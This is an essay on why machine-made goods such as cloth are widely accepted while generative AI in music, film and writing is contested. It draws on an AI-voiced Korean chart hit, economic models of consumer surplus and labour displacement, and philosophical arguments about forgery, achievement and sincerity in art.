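# Why cheaper goods from machine labour are widely welcomed while machine-made creative work is contested

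## What is being compared, and from whose point of view

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person did before. For about two centuries it mostly affected physical work such as spinning, weaving, harvesting and, later, welding. It made many goods cheaper, and people today usually view it favourably, whatever they think of the hardship it caused. Since about 2022, companies have offered the public software that does something similar for writing, pictures and music. This software, called generative AI, learns patterns from very large collections of existing work and produces new text, images or sound on request. It also makes things cheaper, but many people object to it, including some who accept the automation of physical work.

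A shirt and a song illustrate the comparison. Power looms weave the cloth for nearly every shirt on sale, and almost no buyers think about it. The song is "The Adult I Dreamed Of", a rock ballad that reached No. 1 in November 2026 on the Top 100 of Melon, Korea's largest music streaming platform. Pyo reported in *AI music tops local chart* (2026) that the songwriters Lee Yong-seok and Choi Sung-hyuk came up with the idea and wrote the words, while Suno, a generative AI music service, supplied the melody, arrangement and voice. Singers and listeners were still arguing about the song two weeks after it reached No. 1.

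Both products involve human work as well as machines. People at sewing machines still put most shirts together, and the two songwriters reworked Suno's melody and chords and corrected the odd Korean pronunciation in its vocals.

Generative AI can now produce works much longer than a ballad. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction feature in which AI made every image, opened in the United States on 4 December 2026, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026). In *AI movies make leap from short clips to big screen*, Baek (2026) described two fully generated Korean features of 90 and 138 minutes. The music model in Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026) builds songs from text, audio, pictures or video, and changes a single chorus or word when the user asks in plain language.

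### Laundry and dishes

The best-known short statement of the objection comes from Joanna Maciejewska, an author of fantasy and science fiction. On 29 March 2024 she wrote on X that the push for AI was going in the wrong direction. She wanted AI to do her laundry and dishes "so that I can do art and writing", not the other way round. The post drew nearly 3 million views in less than a week, according to Upworthy's *author explains why ai should do mundane jobs instead of art*. The next day she added that she didn't have an actual laundry robot in mind, but wished AI would take away "those tasks we hate", such as doing taxes, instead of "what we love to do and what makes us human".

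*Guiding the use of AI towards cultural benefit*, from the Centre for Technomoral Futures at the University of Edinburgh, takes the reach of the post as a sign that her feeling is widespread, and concludes that people want technology to free their time for creative activity rather than take that activity over. A viral post is weak evidence for this, because its views and likes come from whoever happened to see it and don't show how many people disagreed and scrolled on.

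The remark also doesn't quite fit the shirt and the song. Maciejewska was writing as someone who does her own washing. Nobody loses a wage when a machine at home washes her clothes, whereas weavers wove for a living. (A program that did people's taxes, however, would take work from paid preparers.) So she was comparing an unpaid chore with a vocation, while the shirt and the song both belong to trades. She was complaining about losing something she likes doing, not about lost royalties or the quality of machine prose.

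Alberto Romero, who writes a newsletter on AI, is tired of the quotation. In *Why I Don't Want AI to Do My Chores* (2025), he points out that dishwashers and washing machines already exist, though he grants that somebody still has to load and empty them. His more interesting reply is that chores can be worth doing. He finds a "hidden joy" in them, as the most ordinary way people exercise some control over their lives. If he is right, whether a task is loved or hated depends at least as much on the person as on the kind of work. Some people like ironing, and a copywriter may well hate writing by the fortieth product description of the week.

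### Replacing a person and helping one

A machine can take a person's place in a task (substitution) or help the person do it (augmentation). A railway ticket machine substitutes for the clerk who used to sell the tickets. A sewing machine augments a tailor, who still chooses the cut and guides the cloth. The song concerns creative substitution, in which generative AI supplies text, images, music or a performance in place of a human maker.

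Whether a tool helps or replaces people depends on whose task one looks at. Lee and Choi had spent a decade writing for Korean singers, including Hwang Chi-yeul and Kim Jun-su. Suno helped them make this recording without a singer, so from a singer's point of view it was a substitute. It is harder to say whether a vocalist lost a fee, because nobody can observe whether the duo would otherwise have hired one. Even if they would otherwise not have recorded the song, some human performer still lost the top place on the chart.

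The same uncertainty applies to *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. Cheng (2026) reported in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* that its director, Zack London, regards AI as a tool for making something he otherwise could not, while critics dismiss most such work as slop. The film has human voices and music and a crew of about 31, and London says a full team worked 60-hour weeks for a year, according to *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026). He also describes the AI imagery as a way to save costs. Part of that saving is usually pay that someone would have earned, unless the film would not have been made without AI.

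### Two kinds of worth

Outcome value is the worth a product has regardless of who or what made it. A clean plate is just as useful whether a person or a dishwasher cleaned it. Process value is the worth that depends on a person having done the work. Someone who treasures a letter of condolence loses something on learning that the sender had a program write it, even though the words are the same. Most things have some of both. A birthday cake should taste good, and it also matters a little that somebody's sister baked it.

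The same film can pass one of these standards and fail the other. Anyone who likes the look of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* can buy a cinema ticket to see it, but the Academy that awards the Oscars bars it from the animated film category because the rules there require human craft.

Promoters of generative AI tend to talk about outcomes. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025), which examines how news media and companies describe AI in the arts, lists "artifact over process" and "automation over manual work" among the values in those descriptions. It also cites a 2023 magazine article that called the tools "creative factories". Admirers of the technology thus make the comparison with the mill themselves, and the comparison is fair if a song's value lies only in how it sounds.

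Process value can exist for the audience or for the person doing the work. A fan may value a ballad because a human being sang it. Maciejewska values her hours of writing, and would presumably still value them if nobody read the result. A machine that writes novels can take away the readers and publishers who pay for those hours, though it does not directly stop her from writing, just as a car does not stop anyone from running. If that happens, anyone who can afford to write only because it pays will lose both the activity and the income.

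### Buyer, maker, bystander

Arguments about machines often run together three points of view.

A buyer wants something good at a low price. A fall in price increases consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. A maker could lose income, or an activity worth keeping for its own sake. A bystander, who neither buys nor makes the thing, judges whether it is right for a machine to replace the maker.

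One person can hold all of these positions and, without contradicting herself, judge the same machine differently from each. Suppose a weaver earns 360 coins a year and buys two shirts a year at 10 coins each, and then a power loom halves both the price of shirts and her earnings. She saves 10 coins a year as a buyer but loses 180 as a weaver. She can welcome the cheaper shirts, want the loom gone, and still believe, as a bystander, that the town will be better off with it in the long run. The baker next door also saves 10 coins and loses nothing, and if most people on their street are in the baker's position, a poll there would find the loom popular.

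Reactions to the Korean song divide in much the same way. On 29 November 2026 it took first place on *Inkigayo*, a televised music contest, with no performer on stage to receive the trophy. The Korea Daily's *AI music* (2026) reported that 4,883 of its 4,997 points came from online streaming and none from album sales, social media or live voting. Those streams are the closest thing to a measure of what buyers thought. The makers were less pleased. Beomgyu, whose boy band the song had beaten, remarked only "Click", Korean slang for getting results from an AI with one mouse click. The singer Kim Jae-joong asked whether nobody else felt sorry for artists who actually sweat. Some members of the public wanted music shows to filter out AI songs automatically, while others thought a win on streams alone, without an organised fan vote, proved that the song had moved a lot of people.

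The streams may not prove much. Lee and Choi disclosed the AI voice in the album description, but Melon puts no AI label on the track, so a listener who found the song through a short video may not have known the voice was AI. In The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026), the music critic Park Hee-a thinks the public can no longer tell such music from human-made music, and attributes some of the hostility to this. Someone who streams a song without knowing AI was involved has judged only its outcome value. Buying a shirt is weak evidence too, because someone short of money may buy the cheap one despite disliking how it was made.

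Makers are not all on the same side either. Lee, Choi and London are makers, but so is Coral Hart, a romance author who boasted of using AI to write and self-publish 200 books under 21 pen names, according to the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026). Hart's interests differ from those of a romance author who writes every sentence unaided and competes for the same readers.

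### Physical or creative, outcome or process

One easy assumption is that people want physical goods for the result and creative work for the person behind it. Nathan Murray and Elisa Tersigni come close to saying this in *Of art and artifice* (Open Forum). They argue that nobody minds when a machine makes toasters or car parts, because people want only efficiency from such work, but that applying the same logic to human expression removes what makes art matter.

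But their own opening example is a spoon. They take it from the economist Thorstein Veblen, who observed in 1899 that people prize a hand-wrought silver spoon above a machine-made copy even when they cannot tell the two apart by looking. A spoon is as physical as a toaster. So is a hand-thrown pot, which many buyers want because a potter threw it. In the other direction, somebody drew the pattern on a roll of stock wallpaper, and that was creative work, yet few people who hang the paper wonder who it was. Whether work is physical or creative is therefore a separate matter from whether people value it for its outcome or its process. (Veblen's explanation of the spoon was that it shows off its owner's wealth. A taste for the handmade need not involve any interest in the hand.)

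The comparison can change even for a single song. "The Adult I Dreamed Of" first spread as background music for short videos, where it served a practical purpose, much as wallpaper does, but on the music show *Inkigayo* it competed with people who had rehearsed.

### The hypothesis

The contrast between the shirt and the song implies a hypothesis with two parts. The first is that people welcome cheaper goods made by machines. The second is that they object to machines replacing human creative work, and that their reason is something other than lost income. Either part could be true without the other.

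The claim about cheap goods is too loose to test, because weavers need not welcome the loom. It becomes testable if it is limited to people who do not make their living from the task in question. Protests by weavers alone would then not count against it. It would count against the claim if neighbours with no stake in weaving had sided with the weavers against cloth they could have bought cheaply, or if buyers regularly paid more for handmade versions of plain things that the handwork did not improve. It would also count against it if people were as reluctant to have machines work in warehouses and kitchens as they are to have them write novels.

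Timing also complicates the comparison, because the power loom is much older than generative AI. Nobody alive remembers what cloth cost before the power loom or had a trade ruined by it, so people may be calm about machine-made shirts today only because the change happened long ago. If the public as well as weavers put up similar resistance when the looms were new, the contrast would be between old machines and new ones, and people might come to accept machine-made songs too.

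The claim about creative work would fail if objections faded once the makers were paid, or if they came almost entirely from people who stood to lose something. It would also fail if the public objected just as much when a machine replaced a dockworker who lost the same amount in wages.

Even if it survives, process value may not be the reason. People might object because the work is bad, and then they should object less as it improves. They might object to being fooled about who made it. Or they might object to how companies built the software. One complaint about the Korean song was that an AI trained on existing songs should not compete with the singers. Park doubts that any of this justifies treating music as a special case, since most people already use AI for work in other fields.

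To separate these reasons, suppose that a good song is clearly labelled as made by an AI, that every musician whose recordings were used to train the software agreed and was paid, and that any singer it displaces gets full pay for life. Someone who still thinks the song should not have won the trophy probably believes that a person should have sung it, since the example rules out objections about quality, deception, consent and income.

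## Economic theory: where the gain from automation comes from and who gets it

Of the reasons in that last example, lost income is the easiest to put numbers on, because economists have a standard way of comparing what buyers save with what workers lose. It builds on an 1844 observation by the French engineer Jules Dupuit that people would pay different amounts for the same stone depending on what they wanted it for. Bessen explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) that if stone gets cheaper, existing buyers save money, and others start using it in place of brick or wood, or to pave roads. Consumer surplus is the total gain to both groups.

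### A shirt at 40 coins and at 20

Suppose a shirt costs 40 coins to make, 30 for wages and 10 for materials, and competition between workshops keeps the price at cost. A town buys 60 shirts a month at that price, and would buy one more for each coin off the price. A new machine then cuts the cost to 20 coins: 5 for wages, 10 for materials and 5 for the machine. The price falls to 20 coins, and the town buys 80 shirts a month.

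The 60 people who already bought shirts save 20 coins each, or 1,200 altogether. The 20 new buyers gain less. The most eager would have paid nearly 40 coins and gains almost 20, while the least eager would have paid just over 20 and gains almost nothing. Their gains average 10 coins, or 200 altogether. Together, old and new buyers gain 1,400 coins a month.

Wages in the trade fall by 1,400 coins, from 1,800 (60 shirts at 30) to 400 (80 shirts at 5). Most of the workers will find other work, so they lose less than that. If other work replaces 75% of the lost wages, the workers lose 350 coins and the town's net gain is 1,050.

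If the trade employed nine people at 200 coins a month each, two of them stay and seven leave, and each of the seven is 50 coins a month poorer. Each of the 80 buyers gains at most 20, but together they could compensate the workers in full and still keep three quarters of their gain. When economists call automation a gain, they often mean only that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

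The result depends heavily on what happens to the seven displaced weavers. If none of them ever worked again, they would lose 1,400 coins, exactly what the buyers gained. The sum also leaves out whether anyone enjoyed weaving. To cancel the net gain of 1,050, the work would have to be worth 150 coins a month to each of the seven, on top of the pay. That seems unlikely for a dull job, but it may not be for a novelist or a violinist, since plenty of people accept poor pay to do such work. The usual sum of prices and wages then understates what they lose.

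### When the price stays at 40

If one firm holds a patent on the machine, its rivals still make shirts the old way and cannot sell below 40. The firm can therefore take the whole market by charging 40 or slightly less, and it has no reason to go lower. At 40 it makes 20 coins on each of 60 shirts, a profit of 1,200. At 30 it would make 10 coins on each of 70 shirts, a profit of 700.

The machine saves as much labour per shirt as before, but the owner now gains 1,200 coins a month, the workers lose 375 and the buyers gain nothing. In total, the town is still 825 coins a month better off. But a buyer who sees the same price and seven neighbours out of work may reasonably question whether this is progress. If the patent runs out and rivals copy the machine, the price drops to 20 and buyers get their 1,400, though perhaps twenty years later.

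The gains from generative AI could go mostly to its users or mostly to the companies that sell it. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also works on the economics of AI at Google DeepMind, compared two precedents in a 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Electricity companies are often monopolies, yet most of the benefit of electricity went to the people and firms that used it. With social media, most of the money went to the platforms. Imas expects a lot to depend on whether freely available AI models stay only a few months behind the best private ones, because a company cannot charge much for a product that has close substitutes.

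### Which tasks, and how good the machine is

So far, this section has treated the machine only as a way to lower the wage bill. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) divide a trade into tasks, each done by either people or machines, and distinguish three effects of a new machine.

Making a shirt involves cutting, sewing, pressing and packing. When a machine takes over the sewing, the people who sewed lose that work, which is the displacement effect. Shirts also become cheaper to make, so workshops sell more of them and need more cutters and packers. Shoppers spend the money they save on other things, such as bread or haircuts. This productivity effect adds to the demand for labour. The trade may also gain new tasks that people do better than machines, such as repairing sewing machines or designing patterns for them. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement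 effect and show that in their model it always raises the demand for labour and labour's share of income.

A machine can displace workers even if it is only slightly cheaper than they are. Suppose the sewing machine costs 24 coins a shirt to run instead of 5. With 5 for wages and 10 for materials, a shirt now costs 39. The workshops will still buy the machine, because without it their shirts would cost a coin more than their neighbours'. Buyers gain about 60 coins a month, but the workers lose about 374, nearly as much as with the cheaper machine, so the town ends up roughly 313 coins a month worse off. If the workers could earn their old pay elsewhere, the loss would disappear. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies, and the supermarket self-checkout is a common example.

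Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, doubts that AI will stay at this stage for long. In the same conversation with Patel, he argued that a machine able to replace whole professions would probably also make the economy grow quickly, unless it was only "a hair more productive" than the people it replaced. His argument is about the whole economy, and a single trade can stay at this stage much more easily. A magazine that replaces its illustrator with generated pictures that are slightly cheaper and slightly worse is using a so-so technology. Its readers gain almost nothing and may dislike the pictures for ordinary economic reasons.

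About 60% of national income now goes to wages, and the rest goes to the owners of machines, land and companies. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), wages settle at about 40% of national income in the long run if automation creates no new tasks, and at about 60% if new tasks keep pace with automation. The simulation assumes the rate at which new tasks appear, although a prediction of that rate would be the most useful result.

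Firms may also automate more than is good for them as a group. A firm that replaces its workers keeps the whole saving, while the drop in those workers' spending is spread across all the firms they bought from. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), this leads to too much automation, even when wages adjust or new firms enter. The problem shrinks if the owners of the machines spend their profits. Imas thinks an outright collapse in demand is unlikely for the same reason, since the owners would have to stop both spending and investing.

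### When cheaper goods mean more jobs

A fall in price can create jobs even in the trade being automated. This depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

In Bessen's model, a worker makes $A$ yards of cloth an hour, the hourly wage is $w$, and people buy $D(p)$ yards at price $p$. If wages are the only cost and firms compete, the price is $p = w/A$ and employment is $L = D(p)/A$. If $A$ rises by 1%, each yard needs 1% less labour and costs 1% less, so sales rise by $\epsilon$%, where $\epsilon$ is the price elasticity of demand. Employment therefore changes by about $(\epsilon - 1)$%, rising if the elasticity is above 1 and falling if it is below.

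The town's shirts show how the same trade can first add workers and later lose them. Each coin off the price brings in one more buyer, so the town buys 20 shirts at 80 coins, 40 at 60, 60 at 40 and 80 at 20. If wages were the only cost, everything the town spent on shirts would go to the weavers. A price cut from 80 coins to 60 would raise that spending from 1,600 coins to 2,400, and the trade would need 50% more workers. A cut from 40 to 20 would lower spending from 2,400 coins to 1,600, and the trade would need a third fewer. When shirts are expensive, many people are waiting to afford one. Once nearly everybody has enough shirts, even a steep price cut brings in few new buyers. Bessen proves that several common patterns of demand have such a turning point. By his figures, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while consumption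 rose a hundredfold, so for a long time the mills needed more people.

Machines and materials cost money too, so automation is harder on workers than Bessen's simple formula implies. In the earlier example, wages fell from 30 coins a shirt to 5. To keep the monthly wage bill at 1,800 coins, the town would have had to buy 360 shirts a month, but it would take at most 100 even if they were free.

A simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (October 2026), where AI workers apply for jobs alongside people, produced a similar result. AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity of demand was 1.5, but by only 0.7 points when it was 4. AI did about a third of the work in both cases. Firms facing more elastic demand could expand and give AI new positions, while firms that couldn't expand replaced existing workers with it. An elasticity of 1.5 would protect jobs under Bessen's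 formula, but it was far from enough in this simulation.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that cheaper tasks expand an occupation only if customers respond strongly to price and the worker is also hard to replace. Bessen's weavers met both conditions, the second because a power loom still needed somebody to tend it. If software produces a finished picture from a written description, customers can order many more pictures without giving an illustrator any work. Elastic demand then helps only the people who still do part of the job, such as the art director who chooses among the results.

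For most of these markets, nobody knows the elasticity of demand. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data on consumer demand, so confident claims that cheap software or cheap pictures will create more work than they destroy are guesses for now.

### A picture and a playlist

Commissioned illustration works much like the shirt example. Suppose the small businesses of a town buy 10 pictures a month at 300 coins each, and a generator cuts the cost to 20 coins, mostly the owner's time. If sales rise evenly to 50 as the price falls, the 10 existing customers save a total of 2,800 coins and the 40 new ones gain 5,600. The illustrators lose 3,000 in fees, less whatever they can earn from other work. If buyers find the generated pictures just as good, the generator is a better bargain than the shirt machine was.

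The buyer of a picture, however, is the bakery that wanted a sign or the publisher that wanted a cover, while the people who look at it are mostly others. If a cover costs 300 coins and the publisher prints 10,000 copies, a reader could save at most 0.03 of a coin per copy, and publishers rarely price books that finely. So a reader who dislikes a machine-made cover has almost no saving to weigh against her dislike, even though the publisher has saved a lot.

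Listeners gain even less when machine-made music is added to a subscription service. Suppose a streaming service pays music suppliers from a fixed pool of 100 coins a month, divided in proportion to plays. If machine-made tracks take 10% of the plays, 10 coins a month move from human makers to the people who uploaded those tracks. The subscriber pays the same fee and gains only a wider choice of music.

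Human musicians paid from a fixed pool can lose that money without losing any listeners. Suppose the pool is 100 coins a month. If people played human songs 1,000 times last month, each play earned 0.1 of a coin. If this month they play those songs 1,000 times again and also play machine-made tracks 111 times, the machines' share is 10% and each human play earns only 0.09. A weaver loses money when customers buy someone else's cloth, but these musicians lose money because their own listeners leave the music on for longer and hear machine-made tracks in the extra time.

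Variety has some value. A listener who picks a machine-made lullaby presumably likes it at least as well as the alternatives, although it may simply have come up on an automatic playlist. More variety could also attract new subscribers, and if the pool grew from 100 to about 111, the human makers would earn as much as before. Some music is also sold outside subscriptions. Someone who uses a machine-made tune in an advertisement, and would otherwise have hired a composer, saves money, just as the bakery did.

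The fixed fee stems from a difference between songs and shirts that has little to do with art. Somebody has to sew every shirt, so a sewing machine saves labour on each one sold. A song only has to be made once. Recording and the internet had already made each further play nearly free before generative AI arrived, so software that makes the first copy cheaper can save the listener very little. If a recording costs 10,000 coins and people play it a million times, it costs a hundredth of a coin per play.

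This probably explains part of the difference in reception. People who bought machine-made cloth could see what they had gained, whereas a subscriber who hears a machine-made ballad pays the same as last month and learns that a singer has lost work. Offering listeners a machine-only subscription at half price would test this. If those who had disliked the ballad accepted it at that price, the lack of a discount was a large part of their objection.

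I doubt that the lack of a price cut fully explains the objections to machine-made creative work. If it did, people who buy generated pictures, such as bakeries that save a great deal on signs, should be much less troubled by them than listeners are by generated songs. People should also complain about self-checkouts in much the same terms as the machine-made ballad, since shoppers see no discount there either. The Korean singer who objected to the ballad talked about artists who sweat, and his complaint would make just as much sense if Melon had cut its fee.

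### What people buy when things get cheap

Alex Imas's essay *What will be scarce?* (April 2026) presents a theory of where work goes next that gives process value a much larger role than the surplus calculations do. Imas starts with products whose worth doesn't depend on their maker, such as a table or a phone. He calls these commodities and supposes that AI makes them very cheap.

Cheaper commodities leave people better off even if their pay stays the same. If a household spends 600 of its 1,000 coins on manufactured goods and their prices halve, it has 300 coins to spare. Imas expects much of that money to go on services such as better restaurants, more attentive doctors and music lessons for the children, rather than on more goods, because richer people don't just buy more of what poorer people buy. These services have a high income elasticity, which means spending on them grows faster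 than income.

He then adds a reason to expect this of human services in particular. People pay extra for some things because others want them and can't have them, and this extra is the exclusivity premium. The desire for exclusivity is hard to satisfy, since there is always somebody to compare oneself with. Imas argues from his own bidding experiments that machine-made things command a smaller premium because they seem endlessly reproducible. Spending therefore moves towards what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services whose value depends partly on a human providing them, and jobs follow the spending.

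Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967, strengthens the effect. Suppose a weaver makes one shirt an hour, a barber gives one haircut an hour and both earn the same, so a haircut costs as much as a shirt. Then a machine lets the weaver make ten shirts an hour. If weavers' pay rises, barbers' pay must rise too, or barbers will take up weaving. A haircut ends up costing as much as ten shirts, although the barber works as he did before. People usually treat this as a problem, for instance when it pushes up the cost of schools and hospitals. Imas regards it as useful here, because work that is hard to automate takes a growing share of people's spending.

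Painters and singers play only a small part in this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*, quotes Imas calling artists "red herrings". Imas's examples are nurses, teachers, childcare workers and Starbucks baristas. Starbucks tried automating more of its coffee-making, decided that this had been a mistake and began hiring more staff per shop. By Imas's count, such sectors already employ nearly 50 million Americans. If he is right, process value has very little to do with whether work is creative, and a customer can want a human barista for much the same reason that a fan wants a human singer.

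Much of the statistical support comes from Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*. They used household surveys from the United States and India, and records from 39 countries since the Second World War, to ask why employment moves from farms to factories to services. One possible cause is that people get richer and want different things. Another is that relative prices change. In their estimated model, rising income accounts for over 73% of the predicted movement of employment between sectors. (Imas gives the figure as over 75% and applies it to the movement that actually occurred, which is a stronger claim.)

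Other economists put less weight on income. Comin and colleagues note that an earlier study by Timo Boppart gave income and prices roughly equal weight. Bessen is even more sceptical of income's role in the case of cloth. American income per person rose thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011, while the price of cotton cloth fell to about a thousandth of its earlier level, and he finds it odd to credit income, which changed less, with most of the effect.

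Spending on services is also an imprecise measure of demand for human company. The study by Comin and colleagues divides the economy mainly into agriculture, manufacturing and services, and services include car insurance and phone contracts, which hardly anyone buys for the sake of the person selling them. Similarly, *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2018) shows that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services, but they may want the human labour itself or only the result, such as a haircut. We can't tell which from past spending, because until recently machines couldn't do most of that work.

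The new jobs may also differ from the ones that disappear. According to *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization*, the sectors that grow as people get richer rely heavily on high-skilled and low-skilled workers and less on those in between. An illustrator on a middling income who loses her commissions might retrain as a therapist or start serving coffee.

Imas says that labour's share of all income may fall even while the relational sector grows, and that the theory suits rich countries best. Countries that depend on selling commodities to richer ones may lose those sales if AI lets the richer countries make everything at home. He also told Lichtenberg that the speed of change matters a great deal, since workers can move between sectors much more easily over decades than over a few years.

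### Songs and yurts

Trammell had argued for a gloomier conclusion a few weeks earlier, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins by making the optimistic case better than most optimists do. Let $K$ be the quantity of machine-made goods, $L$ the quantity of human services, and suppose that a person's satisfaction is

$$10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L}).$$

The consumer has only a mild taste for human services, which can give her at most 1 unit of satisfaction, while machine-made goods can give her up to 10. But each additional machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before, and prices depend on how much the last unit adds. If human labour $L$ stays at 1 while the number of machines $K$ grows, the share of spending that goes to human services rises from about 9% when $K$ is 1 to 52% when $K$ is 5 and 99% when $K$ is 10. The share rises because machine-made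 goods become so plentiful that almost nobody will pay for more of them.

Trammell doesn't believe this will happen, mainly because the formula leaves out new inventions. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 making the same argument. They predict that herders will get better at producing horses, cheese and yurts until nobody wants any more, while a song will always need a singer, so people will eventually spend nearly everything on songs. A thousand years later, the share of income spent on songs is still close to zero. People did stop wanting more horses, but by then they could spend their money on new inventions such as cars and telephones.

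He puts this into the formula by letting the ceiling on satisfaction from machine-made goods, $N$, rise as people invent things:

$$N(1 - e^{-K/N}) + (1 - e^{-L}).$$

If $N$ grows in step with $K$ and $L$ stays at 1, the result reverses, and human services' share of spending falls from 50% when $K$ is 1 to about 9% when $K$ is 10 and 1% when $K$ is 100. Whether people keep paying each other or mostly pay the owners of machines therefore depends on how fast invention raises the ceiling $N$, and AI may well speed up invention.

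Being the original hasn't protected other products very well. Trammell's example is Coca-Cola, whose maker controls the supply completely. The original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under 20% today, because rivals kept introducing new drinks. People also have limited time. A concert takes up an evening, so a person might turn down even a free ticket if machines offered something much more enjoyable to do. Land, minerals and unspoilt beaches will stay scarce, as well as human work. Mining already makes up 1.2% of the American economy, slightly more than the arts, entertainment and recreation combined.

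Imas cites Hubmer's finding that richer households buy more labour-intensive things. Trammell cites Hubmer's finding that this preference kept labour's share of American income roughly stable until the early 1980s, after which ever cheaper machines replaced labour faster than rising incomes could make up for it. In a reply beneath Imas's essay, Trammell added that the rich have probably outspent the poor on human services since the Dark Ages, and that one could not predict from this what people would buy once everyone became rich.

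Imas argues that artisans vanished in between because most households were too poor to care who had made a shirt, and a cheap one met their main need. In his account, the wish for a human maker becomes important only after such needs are met. The history is consistent with this explanation, but it is also consistent with people never having much wanted a human maker at all.

The two disagree less than they seem to. Imas is mostly describing the coming decades and Trammell the very long run, and wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls, if the economy grows enough. Trammell also grants that some human work may keep its appeal whatever machines can do. People spend more on watching humans play chess than on watching computers, which play it better. But chess and singing can't provide jobs for everyone else, so Imas's case depends on whether people will still want a human nurse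 or teacher when a machine is as good. He told Patel he would find out by asking people what they would pay for the same service with a human doing a given part of it, and with a machine doing that part. By his account, nobody has yet done this for more than a handful of jobs and products.

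## Philosophical arguments: when it matters that a person did the work

Philosophers have mostly asked whether people would have a good reason to want, say, a human nurse when a machine is just as good. Five reasons come up repeatedly: a person's work can be an achievement, communicate something to someone, produce an irreplaceable object, benefit the person doing it, or form part of a relationship. Several of these apply to cloth and furniture as well as songs, which makes it harder to defend only human-made songs.

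### The false Vermeer

Between the wars, critics thought little of the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren. He planned to forge a Vermeer, let the critics praise it and then reveal that he had painted it. He ground his own lapis lazuli for the blue, used only badger-hair brushes in case a modern bristle stuck in the paint, and worked out how to make new paint crack like old. In 1937 the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled his forgery, *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, and a leading authority on Dutch painting called it "every inch a Vermeer". The buyer had paid the equivalent of £52,000, according to the New Statesman (2021). Van Meegeren kept the secret and painted more forgeries, and he eventually made about £600,000 from forgery.

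Han van Meegeren confessed to forging Vermeers only after the war, when the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling one to Hermann Göring. They believed the painting was a national treasure. He saved himself by proving that he had faked it, and became "something of a national hero", according to The Art Newspaper (2006).

The paint on the *Emmaus* did not change when Han van Meegeren confessed to forging it. The writer Arthur Koestler thought a picture's origin had no bearing on its artistic merit. In his view, a buyer who pays a fortune for an original but has no interest in a copy he couldn't tell from it is at best confused and at worst a snob.

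In *Artistic Crimes*, the philosopher Denis Dutton tells a story about a piano recording. Smith is marvelling at the pianist's speed in some Liszt studies when Jones tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the recording. Smith loses his enthusiasm. Dutton thinks this reaction is reasonable, because Smith had enjoyed the sounds as something a person did with ten fingers, and nobody had played the music at that speed.

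Dutton argues that every work of art is partly a performance, even a painting that has hung in a museum for centuries. Painters in fifteenth-century Italy had to give the Virgin a reddish robe and a blue cloak, a warm colour next to a cool one. Ghirlandaio might shrink the cloak and tone it down with grey, while Filippino Lippi might cover the robe with the cloak altogether. Anyone can see that the colours look good together, but a viewer who knows the rule can also see how the painter got out of a difficulty. Judging an achievement means knowing roughly what the maker was trying to do and what stood in the way, and a forgery gives false information about both. Dutton grants that van Meegeren achieved something. But imitating Vermeer's style in the twentieth century is a different achievement from painting that way in the seventeenth. (The people who made a hero of van Meegeren were presumably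 admiring yet another one, since he had swindled Göring.)

Dutton's argument doesn't rule out help from machines. He imagines listeners one day complimenting a record company on its "tempo-engineering", and says he wouldn't oppose it. He objects when people are led to mistake one achievement for another, so a clear label on a machine-made ballad would remove the fault he finds in a forgery. The label wouldn't settle how much there is to admire in the ballad. The philosopher Kendall Walton, commenting on an early draft of Dutton's article, remarked that if God is all-powerful, making the Grand Canyon was hardly an achievement, because it was too easy. Much the same seems true of a program that can produce hundreds of ballads, though the engineers who built it achieved a great deal.

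Some philosophers tie a work of art even more closely to its making. Davies (2005), in *Précis de Art as Performance*, identifies the work with the artist's activity, which the canvas or score merely completes. He points out that museums hang Picasso's early sketches beside the finished painting, and that people care whether Vermeer used a camera obscura, a device for projecting an image. Gregory Currie once held a similar view, but in *The agency in art* (2021) he argues that the work is the thing on the wall, which might have come about in some other way. If the *Mona Lisa* had been the accidental result of a paint spill, it would still be the *Mona Lisa*, but it might deserve no appreciation. Currie notes that the dispute makes little practical difference, because on both views a viewer has to know how the picture came about. Both views therefore imply that a generated picture deserves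 a different response from an identical painted one.

The argument does not seem to apply to shirts. Currie and Walton both reject, for art, what Walton called the cobbler model, on which how a picture was made matters as little to a viewer as how a shoe was made matters to its wearer. Currie allows that some people care who made their shoes, but someone who cares only about fit and wear still values them as shoes. He holds that nobody can value a painting as art while being indifferent to how it was made.

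Dutton's argument depends too much on the word "art". He says that a reference to origins is part of the concept of art. Someone who enjoys the look of a generated film can reply that she enjoys it whether or not it counts as art. The story about the pianist is more persuasive than the definition, because most people can imagine being Smith.

### A poem about grief

Suppose a widow writes twelve lines about her husband's death, and a program produces the same twelve lines when somebody asks it for a sad poem. A poem about grief says something only if someone means it, and the program has lost nobody. A reader who took comfort from the thought that another person had felt this way would have been mistaken about the second poem, however good it was. (An AI that had feelings could perhaps write sincerely about them, but it still wouldn't have buried a husband.)

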